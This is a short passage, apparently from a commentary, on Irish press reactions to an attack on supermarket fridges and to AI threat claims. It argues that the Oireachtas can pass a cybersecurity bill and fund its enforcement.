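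The attack on supermarket fridges brought the discussion back to ordinary security. On 2 November, an editorial in The Irish Times (2026) treated the attack as a sign of threats to come, though nobody has shown that AI was involved.

On 6 December The Irish Times published O'Connell's column, which mocked the alarm, and an editorial headed "AI threat requires a response", which called for action. A reader could reasonably agree with both, since a company may exaggerate a danger that is still worth preparing for. Companies and governments elsewhere make most decisions about the models themselves, but the Oireachtas can pass the cybersecurity bill, and the Irish government can pay for the staff to enforce it, without waiting for them.
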